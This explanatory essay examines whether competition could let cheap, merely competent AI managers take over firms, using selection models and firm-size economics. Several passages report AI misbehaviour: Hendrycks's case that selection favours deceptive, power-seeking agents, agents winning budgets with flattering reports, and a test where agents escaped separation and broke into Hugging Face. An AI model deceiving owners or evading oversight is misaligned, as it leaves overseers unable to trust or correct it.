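# Could competition put merely competent AI systems in charge of firms?

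## What the argument claims and what it means to run a firm

Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could come to run a large share of firms because they would cost less than human managers, even if they managed no better than the best of them. If an AI system can manage an ordinary firm adequately for a small fraction of a manager's pay, a firm that uses one can charge less, and its rivals must then cut costs or lose customers. The argument combines an old idea in economics, that competition replaces whole firms as well as their products, with a newer claim about how cheap management could become.

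For example, a small online shop that sells through Amazon can use the company's AI tool, Seller Assistant. The version introduced in September 2025 monitored stock levels, flagged slow-moving goods before they ran up storage fees, suggested markdowns and drafted plans for growth. It acted once the seller approved. A year later, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced workflows that restock goods and adjust prices around the clock, within limits that the seller sets. Sellers can also run their Amazon businesses from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*).

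Shops outside Amazon have rougher tools. In September 2026 Anthropic published free starter code for two kinds of assistant, one for shoppers and one for merchants. In *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce*, Banerjee (2026) presented a version for WooCommerce, a program for building online shops, and described it as an experiment in which merchants should stay in charge of their catalogue, checkout and customer relationships. An owner who combined such tools could leave prices, orders and customers' questions to AI agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) and check on the shop once a week.

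### Three meanings of running a firm

Whether the agents in that shop "run" it depends on what running a firm means. It can mean handling daily operations, which include prices, purchases, schedules, refunds, hiring and budgets. It can also mean setting strategy, which is deciding what to sell, to whom, and when to change the business altogether. A third meaning is holding the owner's power to appoint a manager, judge the results and dismiss the manager. The shopkeeper has handed most of the daily operations to the agents, but still sets the strategy and can dismiss them by closing an account.

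Software already does a lot of the daily management in some large companies. *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, points to delivery and ride-hailing platforms, where algorithms hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss the drivers. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has 23,700 employees and about eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 for each employee. Human executives are still in charge of those algorithms.

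Strategy may be harder to hand over. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, AI systems that choose among business models tend to settle on one and stop looking, even when better ones remain untried. A person who introduces a new business model can restart the search. But the model they settled on can earn high profits for a long time, which gives managers little reason to change it. An AI-run firm with a stale strategy could therefore survive for years in a market that changes slowly.

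The owner of a small shop can dismiss its manager, and in a company with many shareholders a board of directors holds that power on their behalf. AI can weaken this power even where the manager is human. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) analyse a chief executive who can get private advice from AI. This executive needs the directors' advice less and so shares less information with them. In their model, firms respond by appointing boards that are less independent, which restores the flow of information but also makes the executive harder to remove.

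In an AI-run firm, an AI system makes the ordinary management decisions (prices, purchases, hiring, budgets), regardless of who owns the firm. In an AI-assisted firm, human managers use AI but make the decisions themselves. There is no sharp line between the two. A seller who approves each of Seller Assistant's proposals has an AI-assisted firm, but moves towards an AI-run firm by setting wide limits and letting the workflows run.

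### How good is "merely competent"?

A merely competent AI manager can run an ordinary firm about as well as an average human manager, but not as well as the best ones. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a similar line. It uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that, judged on its own, at least matches the average person but does not beat the best person at every task. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at every task and also at coordination. Coordination here means how well the members of a firm work together, which determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

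In their numerical example, an AI that matches the average person working alone is far less competent than a well-chosen team. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills *a* and *b*, that is 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), so a weakness in either skill lowers the whole firm's competence. A coder working alone reaches only 1.8, and the average person working alone about 1.7. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so it reaches 5. Similarly, in management, an AI system that is a fair substitute for a shopkeeper who does everything alone may be a poor one for a company's team of specialists in finance, purchasing and law.

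For many small firms, though, the realistic alternative to an AI manager is no professional manager. A reader's comment on *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, suggests that small companies that can't afford a professional project manager would use an automated one, even if the professional would do better.

An argument based on superhuman management would be different. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh imagines AI versions of the most talented executives and engineers, copied by the thousand, and a central AI on which a company like Google might spend $100 billion a year in computing. He is only 25% confident in this picture. Such firms would win because they were better. Merely competent AI managers could also be copied, so a firm could add another for the price of the computing it uses, whereas skilled human managers are scarce.

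### Creative destruction

Economists call a firm already in a market an incumbent and a newly started one an entrant. A firm exits when it closes or leaves the market. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought this turnover was the main fact about capitalism. In *Creative Destruction*, Schumpeter (1950) wrote that it changes the structure of the economy from within, "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one". He was thinking of new goods and production methods, and also of new ways to organise a firm.

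Schumpeter's own example is retail. When the shops in a neighbourhood compete on service and atmosphere rather than price, more shops of the same type may only divide up the same customers, and prices may even rise. The serious threat to the old shops comes from new kinds of retailer, such as supermarkets, chain stores, department stores and mail-order firms. An AI-run shop that sold the same goods in the same way, but with cheaper management, would fall between these cases. Schumpeter reserved his strongest claims for rivals with "a decisive cost or quality advantage", and whether cheap management amounts to one depends on management's share of a firm's costs.

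He also argued that the threat of a new rival can change how incumbents behave before the rival arrives. And because the process may take decades or longer to show its full effects, the state of a market at one moment is a poor guide to it. Economists now use the term "market selection" for the part of this process in which firms with lower costs or better products grow while others shrink or exit.

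### The argument in six steps

Put together, cheap AI management and market selection give the following argument.

| Step | Claim | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system can manage an ordinary firm about as well as an average human manager. | An agent that handles single tasks well may still ruin a firm over a year as small mistakes pile up. |
| 2 | AI management costs far less than human management. | Managers' pay may be a small part of a firm's costs, and people who check the AI's work need paying too. |
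| 3 | Cheap management makes it easier to start a firm. | Capital, licences and the lack of a customer base may stop more entrants than a manager's pay does. |
| 4 | More entrants compete, and prices fall. | Buyers may pay extra for products with people behind them. |
| 5 | Firms with higher costs exit or delegate management to AI. | Incumbents can use AI as a tool, keep their human managers and offer something that cheaper rivals lack. |
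| 6 | The share of AI-run firms rises, although no AI outperforms the best managers. | The best human-run firms may grow too, leaving AI-run firms numerous but small. |

Step 2 leads to step 3 because a manager's pay is a fixed cost, one that does not change with output. A shop owes the same salary whether it sells ten lamps a week or a thousand, so the salary is hardest for small and new firms to afford.

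Published versions of the argument usually assume more than mere competence. An early example is "The Production Web", a story in Critch's (2021) *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, managers automate most of their own jobs, and companies that hold back fall behind. Eventually, even worried board members cannot tell whose interests their companies serve. But the automated companies also close deals faster and negotiate more creatively, so they win on quality as well as cost. *Looking back from 2041* comes closer to the version that assumes only competence, since its slow adopters go out of business in the 2030s because they cannot compete on price. Both are scenarios and offer no evidence that each step would follow from the last.

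Some early evidence on step 4 comes from *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which reports three studies with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed computer games with an AI coding agent, and others bought the games. Games that the AI designed on its own did better than those of the human producers, including professional creatives. Buyers who learned that a person had designed a game were not willing to pay more for it. This counts against a general preference for human-made products, at least for games. The studies did not cover purchases such as choosing an accountant or a nursery, where buyers have more reason to care who is in charge.

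On step 5, *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists three options for a firm facing AI-driven disruption: adopt AI, differentiate itself through things like trust, expertise and human contact, or compete directly with the cheaper technology. Its reading of history is that firms that choose either of the first two are more likely to survive. This is a fair objection to the prediction that incumbents will exit, but a weaker one to the prediction that AI will end up managing them, because "adopting AI" can mean anything from buying a forecasting tool to letting an agent set the budget.

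Managers' attitudes may slow the second kind of adoption. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which managers considered using AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. They rated human oversight as very important even for simple, standardised tasks, and as more important for complex ones. Running a firm is more complex than most entry-level work, so managers would probably be at least as cautious about handing it to AI. But these are stated preferences, and managers may be less willing to pay for oversight when a competitor has just cut its prices.

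### Two routes to a handover

AI could end up in charge of much of the economy either because existing firms delegate decisions to it or because new firms run by AI replace them. The two routes would leave different evidence.

In a handover within firms, existing firms pass management decisions to AI step by step. Drago, in *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, describes how this might happen in office-based companies with more than 500 employees. When AI agents can do entry-level work at half the cost or less, companies first hire fewer juniors. As the agents improve, they replace successive layers of management until, in some firms, the board decides that it no longer needs a human chief executive. Drago's account does not rely on superintelligence, but by the last stage, which he calls the most speculative, the agents are better than the executives they replace. He lists factors that could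 slow the process, including regulation, sceptical leaders, unions and weak competition. Trials and surveys of human-run firms are the natural evidence for this route because they can record which decisions people have given up.

In a handover between firms, AI-run firms take market share from human-run firms, which shrink or close. The consultancy BCG's article *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes a hypothetical insurer with no employees that launches with premiums 50% lower than its rivals'. BCG does not know whether such firms are five years away or fifteen. This kind of handover can happen without any incumbent trusting an AI system, as long as an entrant does and customers switch to it. The relevant evidence is therefore in records of entry, exit and market share, and in the accounts of businesses that AI agents already run.

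The two routes could also differ in speed. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with two paths in their model, both concerning workers rather than managers. They score coordination on a scale where their best human coordinators reach 0.97, and where above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker. On the first path, they hold the AI's coordination at 0.96 and raise its task skills gradually from 3 to 3.4. A firm that mixes people and AI sheds its human specialists little by little until none remain. On the second path, they hold the AI's task skills at 4 and improve its coordination from 0.80. Near 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, the human firms disappear, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the example gives a reason to doubt that slow adoption inside existing firms means the whole change must be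 slow.

In practice the routes will mix, because an incumbent that expects a cheaper rival may delegate to AI before the rival opens. A low count of AI-run entrants would then understate the competitive pressure on other firms.

### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

AI agents can now carry out routine parts of a small online business, such as restocking and repricing, and a single agent can pursue a difficult goal for a long time. They are much worse at working together. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test set up their own message board, although their developers had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The visible effects on firms have been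 modest so far. Start-ups employ fewer people, organisation charts have fewer layers, and demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work is steady or rising.

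## Theory: does competition favour the better-run firm?

Economic models typically assume that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that real managers rarely know how to do so, and around 1950 economists defended the assumption by arguing that competition removes badly run firms.

### Better than actual rivals

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the objection. A manager who cannot foresee the future faces a range of possible results for every choice. These ranges overlap, so the aim of maximising profit does not single out any one action. But firms that make a profit still survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and those that make losses disappear. To make a profit, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

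The "merely competent" claim rests on this idea. An AI manager's firm only has to do better than its competitors, so the manager does not need to find the best possible prices or suppliers, and its low cost counts as much as its decisions. How good it must be therefore depends on the rivals. The standard may be low among poorly run local shops and high in a market with several excellent firms. Alchian's argument explains how AI-run firms could survive, but a firm can survive for decades without taking customers from anyone. To take over the market, AI-run firms would also have to grow faster than their rivals.

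Alchian's prediction is about the whole set of firms and does not require any one firm to change. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving, even though the travellers didn't know. Similarly, if wages rise and every businessman says he will not adjust his workforce, firms that already use less labour will still have lower costs and a better chance of survival. What managers say about delegating to AI is therefore weak evidence about whether AI-run firms will replace other firms.

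Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair tosses once a second for eight hours a day and stops when the loser of the first toss catches up. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A business that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we cannot tell without knowing how many businesses started. AI-run firms could be very cheap to launch, and if people start 100,000 of them, a few will do very well even if the agents are poor managers.

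### Friedman's stronger version and its critics

Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns. His reason was that a business whose decisions happen to fit that aim "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other businesses lose resources and need outside money to keep going.

If, as this version holds, only firms close to the best possible survive, a merely competent AI manager is safe only while its low cost makes up for its weaker decisions, and a better AI system would soon displace it. But a firm that pays a human for work that AI does equally well for less is not maximising profit either, so Friedman's argument implies that it will lose ground.

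Edith Penrose objected to the comparison with biology in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Animals cannot choose their traits, but managers make plans and try to change their market. She also argued that competition among firms depends on the motives Alchian had set aside. Animals compete because they multiply until they crowd one another, whereas new firms appear because people want to make money. Cheap AI management will likewise lead to many new firms only if people expect to profit from starting them.

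Sidney Winter first objected in 1964 that selection can only work on behaviour that lasts. If a firm sets good prices by luck this year and changes its method next year, its growth does not spread the good method. Winter later developed this idea with Richard Nelson. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes their model, in which profit maximisers do come to dominate because they have the most earnings to reinvest. But prices in the model are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology, so one type of firm is always the fittest. Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions.

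### How fast a growth advantage spreads

Suppose that a market has only two types of firm, AI-run and human-run, and that *s* is the AI-run firms' share of sales. If their sales grow faster by *g* per year, the share follows what biologists call the replicator equation:

d*s*/d*t* = *g* · *s*(1 − *s*)

The product *s*(1 − *s*) is close to zero when one type of firm has very little of the market and largest when each type has half. With *g* at 10%, AI-run firms that start with 1% of sales gain about 0.1 percentage points in the first year. At a share of 50%, they gain 2.5 points a year.

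Under this equation, the ratio of AI-run firms' sales to human-run firms' sales, *s*/(1 − *s*), grows at the steady rate *g*. For AI-run firms' share of sales to go from 1% to 50%, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/*g* years, or about 4.6/*g*.

| Growth advantage (*g*) | Years from 0.1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 345 | 230 | 110 |
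| 10% | 69 | 46 | 22 |
| 30% | 23 | 15 | 7 |

A small share after ten years would therefore be weak evidence about where the process ends. At *g* = 10%, the share takes about as long to grow from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%.

The size of *g* depends on how much more profit AI-run firms make, how much of it they reinvest, how easily they can raise money and how readily customers switch. For example, a human-run shop with $500,000 of capital might earn $50,000 a year, a return of 10%. An AI-run shop of the same size that saves $30,000 on management would earn 16%. If both owners reinvest half their profits and raise no other money, the shops grow at 5% and 8%. Then *g* is 3%, and the move from 1% to 50% takes about 150 years. Outside investment could speed this up a lot. Lower prices could too, if customers care about them, but they leave less profit to reinvest. Long contracts and loyal customers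 slow it down. These numbers are invented, and only records of real firms can show how strongly growth follows efficiency.

The equation also leaves out firms that change type. Suppose a fraction *c* of the human-run share switches to AI management each year, which adds *c*(1 − *s*) to the right-hand side. With *g* at 2% and *c* at 3%, AI-run firms go from 1% to half the market in about 19 years instead of 230. So imitation could bring about a fast handover even if market selection is weak. Alchian also gave imitation a large role. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

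### Why survivors need not maximise profit

Friedman's claim has a gap unrelated to speed. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary randomly around an average. The owner decides how much money to withdraw and how much risk to take, and the firm fails when its capital runs out. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of the owner's withdrawals, since earnings that never leave the firm are no use to its investors. They also assume that returns diminish as the firm's capital grows and that every course of action carries some risk.

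Under these assumptions, an owner who maximises profit lets capital build up to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because any further dollar is worth more outside the firm than in it. But a firm with a ceiling on its reserves is certain to meet a run of losses long enough to wipe it out, though this may take a long time.

An owner who takes out less than the firm earns on average can let the reserves grow without limit, which gives the firm a chance of lasting for ever. In the simplest case, the firm starts with capital *y*, earns *m* a year on average with variance *v*, and pays out a constant *w* that is less than *m*. Its chance of never failing is

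1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*v*)

For example, suppose a firm starts with $500,000 and earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000. If it pays out $60,000 a year, it has a 63% chance of lasting forever. The chance falls to 22% if it pays out $90,000 a year, and to zero if it pays out $100,000.

Such cautious owners can still attract investors if their firms are more productive than others, because they can pay the going return and keep some money in reserve. As new firms keep entering, cautious survivors accumulate while profit maximisers fail, until almost no firms in the market maximise profit.

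This result is about caution with cash, and the surviving firms may still make good decisions about prices and staff. The model also leaves out competition for customers, which is central to the argument about AI-run firms. But it does show that a firm's age is a poor measure of what it earns for its owners. An AI manager told to keep the firm in business would hoard cash and probably outlast one told to pay its owner as much as possible.

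The selection argument would hold if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no profit-seeking investor would then fund anything else. Dutta and Radner find that even the shortest delay in copying makes the argument fail. AI management comes closer to instant copying than human management does, because an owner can duplicate a good agent in minutes. But a firm also has premises, supplier terms and a reputation, which take much longer to copy.

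### When efficiency and correct beliefs win

A firm's growth advantage may change as the market does. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied this by letting prices respond to what firms produce. In their main model, firms can grow only by reinvesting their revenue, and all owners foresee prices correctly. Survival depends on the return on the firm's capital multiplied by the owner's discount factor, the weight the owner gives to next year relative to this year. If two owners are equally patient, the one with the consistently higher return drives the other out.

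A patient owner can make up for worse management. Suppose one firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives a product of 1.045. Another firm turns each dollar into only $1.09, but its owner has a discount factor of 0.97, which gives 1.057. The second firm takes over because its product is higher, even though it is less profitable. AI-run shops whose owners want quick payouts could similarly lose their advantage to family businesses with patient owners.

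Efficient firms can lose out to inefficient ones even when all owners are equally patient. In one example, four firms make two goods that consumers want in nearly fixed proportions. The first firm makes mostly one good, the second makes mostly the other, and together they could outproduce the other two. But when the first firm grows, it makes so much of its main good that the price collapses, and the same then happens to the second firm. If the goods are hard enough to substitute for each other, only the two inefficient firms survive. An efficient newcomer can lose all its money even if it starts with a third of the capital in the market.

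The example depends on extreme tastes and no outside finance, so it shows what could go wrong more than what is likely to happen. The effect of crowding does carry over to AI. If AI-run shops are cheap to start and all sell similar things, their prices may fall until *g* is zero or negative, while human-run firms elsewhere are unaffected.

Adding investors helps only if they judge firms correctly. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines whether competition also drives out investors with wrong beliefs. The answer depends on whether markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. In complete markets with bounded total wealth, only discount factors and beliefs determine which investors survive. Investors sell claims on events they think unlikely and buy claims on events they expect, so wealth flows to whoever is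 right about what happens.

In a simple case with independent, repeated events, each person's score is the logarithm of their discount factor minus a penalty for wrong beliefs, and the person with the highest score outlasts the others. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has a penalty of about 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.98, they score −0.041 and outlast someone with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95, who scores −0.051. The theory needs some care in more complicated cases. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the original paper's theorems, on when a trader's share of wealth must shrink to nothing.

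When markets are incomplete, people with wrong beliefs can gain a larger share of wealth even if they are no more patient than others. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, people with correct beliefs may reasonably save less and spend more now, so their share of wealth shrinks. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on every mistake that a shop's AI manager might make. Investors who are too optimistic about AI could therefore keep badly managed AI-run firms in business for a long time. A rise in the share of firms run by AI would not, then, prove that those firms were better or cheaper.

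### Does selection apply to the AI systems themselves?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the selection argument from firms and investors to AI systems. In one of his scenarios, which resembles Critch's "Production Web", companies delegate more and more to AI to keep up with competitors, and drop their checks on it after months or years without a correction. He argues that agents with looser rules tend to do better, since an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. He concludes that the most successful agents are likely to be deceptive and to seek power.

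He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some types must spread faster than others.

**Inheritance** is easier for AI-run firms than for human-run ones. A talented manager's successor may do everything differently, whereas a copied AI agent keeps the same model and instructions. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) compares a firm's routines to genes, and in an AI-run firm many of those routines would be stored as software. But the owner usually rents the model from a developer. When the developer replaces it, thousands of firms may change their behaviour on the same day, the kind of instability that worried Winter.

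**Variation** is more doubtful, because many AI-run firms may use copies of the same few models. The AI-run share could still rise, since the replicator equation requires only a difference between AI-run and human-run firms, which could exist even if all the AI-run firms used the same model. But for AI management to improve through selection, AI-run firms must also differ from one another. Their owners can give them different goods, budgets and instructions, and cheap copies make it easy to try a hundred versions of a shop. That is probably enough variation to discover which products and instructions work.

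Competition does not protect against mistakes that all firms share. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 10% chance of misreading a change in demand. If their errors are independent, about 100 firms will get it wrong. If they all use the same model and make the same errors, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 will. Hendrycks expects plenty of variety among AI systems, partly because users will adapt models to their own needs and partly because mixed groups make better decisions, much as farmers plant several kinds of seed in case of disease. But a farmer owns the whole field and so benefits from variety across it, whereas each firm's owner has reason to pick the model that looks best, even if every other firm has picked it. Alchian also valued imitators who copy imperfectly and find an improvement by accident, which exact copying rules out.

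**Differing success** holds, but it may not reward good management. A model can spread because it writes good code or comes free with other software, even if it is mediocre at running shops. Selection also happens inside firms, and Harré uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, to separate it from selection between firms. An agent may get a larger budget because its reports impress the owner, even as the firm does worse. Hendrycks similarly lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. Losses would eventually count against a firm that funds such agents, but selection between firms can take decades.

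His full conclusion also depends on AI being much more than competent. He expects it to surpass people in speed, memory and learning until they can't compete with it in any intellectual task. A merely competent AI manager's only advantages are that it is cheap and easy to copy. Those could be enough to spread AI management, but they give less reason to expect that owners will lose control of it. Owners can replace an agent that hoards cash or breaks the law, as long as they notice and mind. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have modelled a market in which owners may not notice.

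## How good an AI manager must be to compete on cost

Alchian's argument implies that an AI-run firm can have a worse manager than its rivals, as long as it saves enough on management to make up the difference. A simple model of the firm shows how much worse that manager can be.

### Lucas's model of the manager

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, explained the mix of large and small firms by assuming that people differ in their talent for management. The most talented run firms and the rest work for them. A better manager gets more out of the same workers and so hires more of them. But nobody can supervise an unlimited number of people, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Guner, Ventura and Xu (2007), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Size-Dependent Policies*, write out a full version of the model, in which people become managers only if it pays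 better than a job, so the least talented manager earns exactly what a worker does.

In a simplified version, a firm with *n* workers produces

*A* · *n*^γ

units a year. *A* is the quality of its management, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that measures how well the firm copes with growth. If γ is 0.85, a firm that doubles its workforce produces only 80% more. The firm's yearly cost is *F* + *w* · *n*, where *F* is its fixed cost, including the manager's pay, and *w* is the wage. The cost of each unit is therefore

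(*F* + *w* · *n*) / (*A* · *n*^γ)

Hiring more people spreads the fixed cost over more units but stretches the manager further. Unit cost is lowest when the firm has γ/(1 − γ) · *F*/*w* workers. At that size, fixed cost is a share 1 − γ of total cost and wages are the rest. Putting this number of workers back into the expression gives the lowest possible unit cost:

*k* · *w*^γ · *F*^(1−γ) / *A*

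Here *k* depends only on γ. If an AI-run firm and a human-run firm pay the same wage and have the same γ, their lowest unit costs are equal when

A_AI / A_human = (F_AI / F_human)^(1−γ)

This ratio is the break-even competence, the lowest quality of management, relative to a human manager's, at which the AI-run firm can match the human-run firm's unit cost. The formula adapts Lucas's 1978 model, which was not about AI, and the dollar figures below are illustrations.

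### A shop with a $6,000 manager

Suppose a lamp shop's human manager costs $60,000 a year, its workers cost $40,000 each, it has no other fixed costs, and γ is 0.85. Its cost per lamp is lowest with 8.5 workers, which brings its total cost to $400,000. If it sells 40,000 lamps a year at that size, each lamp costs it $10.

An AI manager that costs a tenth as much, $6,000 a year, breaks even if it gets 71% (0.1^0.15) of the output that the human manager would get from the same workers. At a hundredth of the cost, $600 a year, it breaks even at 50%.

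The bar is this low because the AI-run shop can be much smaller, and a mediocre manager does less harm in charge of one worker than in charge of eight. The best size is proportional to *F*, so the shop with the $6,000 manager needs only 0.85 of a full-time worker. At break-even it spends $40,000 a year and sells 4,000 lamps, which cost it $10 each. Ten such shops would replace the human-run one.

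If the AI system instead took over the existing shop and kept all 8.5 workers, the total cost would fall only from $400,000 to $346,000. To keep unit costs from rising, the AI manager would need to be 86.5% as good as the human, and even a free one would need to be 85% as good. So an AI manager that is 75% as good could run competitive new shops but would raise unit costs in an old one. This is a reason to expect AI-run firms to start taking business from human-run firms before existing firms replace their managers with AI, at least where small firms are practical.

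Firms cannot always shrink to the size that is best in the model. With a manager that costs $600, that size is less than four hours of work a week. If every firm needs at least one full-time worker, the minimum quality an AI manager needs to compete at that price is 63% instead of 50%.

"71% as good" may also overstate how close the AI manager is to human ability. Guner and colleagues measure talent on a scale where output rises with talent to the power 1 − γ. On that scale, an AI manager that gets 71% of the output has only a tenth of the human's talent, so it breaks even at a tenth of the human's price.

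### Costs that AI management leaves in place

Most shops also pay rent, insurance and licence fees. If management is only half of the $60,000 fixed cost and AI cuts the cost of management by 90%, the fixed cost falls to $33,000 and the bar rises to 91%. A free AI manager would lower the bar only to 90%.

Checking the AI system's work costs money too. In the original shop, where all the fixed cost is management, suppose the owner spends one day a week on checks, and this time is worth $12,000 a year. AI management then costs $18,000 in total, and the bar is 83%.

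In this model, wages make up 85% of the firm's spending, so they affect unit cost much more than fixed costs do. Cutting the cost of labour by a third lowers unit cost as much as cutting the fixed cost by nine-tenths. A firm may therefore gain more by using AI to do its workers' tasks than by using it to replace the manager, and a firm with a human manager can also use AI this way.

The bar also depends on γ.

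| γ | Fixed cost falls to a tenth | Fixed cost falls to a hundredth | Only half of fixed cost falls to a tenth | Fixed cost falls to a tenth, workforce unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 63% | 40% | 89% | 82% |
| 0.85 | 71% | 50% | 91% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 63% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 79% | 97% | 96% |

Restuccia and Rogerson (2008), in *Policy distortions and aggregate productivity with heterogeneous establishments*, use 0.85 for the equivalent number in their model, citing direct estimates and calibrations. Guner and colleagues got 0.802 by adjusting γ until their model reproduced the sizes of American workplaces. But Basu and Fernald (1995), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, found that output in a typical American industry rises in proportion to its inputs or slightly less, which suggests a γ close to 1. Their later estimates range from 0.8 to 1, and they warn that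 data for whole industries push such estimates up. If γ is close to 1, cheap management is worth very little, and as γ approaches 1, the most talented manager ends up hiring everyone else.

### Many small firms or a few large ones

If the cost argument is right, AI-run firms would tend to be small and numerous, because the best size shrinks in proportion to *F*. They could make up most firms but only a small part of the economy. According to Guner and colleagues, 70.7% of American workplaces had fewer than ten employees in 1997, but they had only 14.6% of all employees. The 2.6% of workplaces with 100 or more employees had 44.9%.

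AI could also change γ, which corresponds roughly to what Imas and colleagues call coordination, while *A* corresponds to competence. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that the usual limits on firm size, such as slow communication and employees who shirk, may not apply to AI agents. A firm whose agents learn from their own output could copy each improvement to all of them, so its costs might keep falling as it grew. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) adds that dominant firms could train better agents on private data, attract more users and so collect more data. In that case, a few very large AI-run firms could beat the small ones.

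The effect may differ between industries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will break firms up in fields where knowledge quickly goes out of date, because a firm's own AI tools soon fall behind the latest general models. For now, poor coordination between AI agents seems to favour small firms. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Agents have improved since but still coordinate poorly.

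### Who leaves when prices fall

A firm that only matches its rivals' unit cost has no effect on the price, but if AI-run firms have lower costs, more of them will enter. One model of what happens next is *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (Jovanovic, 1982), in which owners learn how efficient their firm is by running it. Efficient firms expand, and the others shrink and close. This explains why small firms both grow faster and fail more often than large ones. AI management could shorten the learning period, because the first hundred shops to use a particular AI manager would show later owners roughly what to expect.

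In the model in Hopenhayn (1992), *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, a firm's productivity changes at random from year to year. An entrant pays a start-up cost that it cannot recover, then finds out how productive it is. A firm closes once its productivity drops below a certain level. New firms keep entering until their expected profits just cover the start-up cost.

If AI managers are 80% as good as the shop's human manager and cost a tenth as much, an AI-run shop can supply a lamp for $8.85. If starting such a shop costs almost nothing, new ones will keep opening until the price is close to that. At $8.85, the human-run shop does best to cut its workforce from 8.5 to fewer than four, which leaves about $26,600 for its manager after wages, instead of $60,000. A 12% fall in price has cut the manager's income by 56%. Even a small price cut lowers this income a lot, because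 in Lucas's model it varies with about the 6.7th power of the price when γ is 0.85.

A manager who could earn $40,000 in a job would leave. But a more talented manager whose earnings fell from $200,000 to about $89,000 would have good reason to stay. The least talented managers therefore leave first, since they were earning little more than a wage to begin with. The best ones stay, but with smaller firms and lower pay. Some less talented owners will also stay because they like being their own boss or could not easily find a job.

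Competition deters would-be owners before it drives out existing ones. Someone who has already paid for shelves and signs will stay open as long as the shop covers its running costs, but a newcomer also needs to earn back the start-up cost. The number of human-run firms might therefore fall at first because nobody replaces the owners who retire. Restuccia and Rogerson assume that 10% of establishments close each year. At that rate, the number of human-run firms would halve in about six and a half years if no new ones opened, even if AI-run rivals forced nobody out.

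AI-run firms would also account for many of the closures. In Hopenhayn's model, under fairly general conditions, new firms are the most likely to fail, and cheap management would lead to many new firms.

In this model, a high start-up cost protects incumbents, so turnover is low and weak firms last longer. *AI as "Co-founder" (2025)* argues that the need for legal, marketing and software expertise burdens new firms most, and that generative AI can replace some of that expertise. If so, incumbents lose part of their protection. The effect of a lower fixed cost is less certain. Under one common assumption about profits, it lets weaker firms survive. But in one of Hopenhayn's examples, cutting the fixed cost by 90% lowers the price from 9.1 to 4.3, and the productivity a firm needs to stay open rises by 65%.

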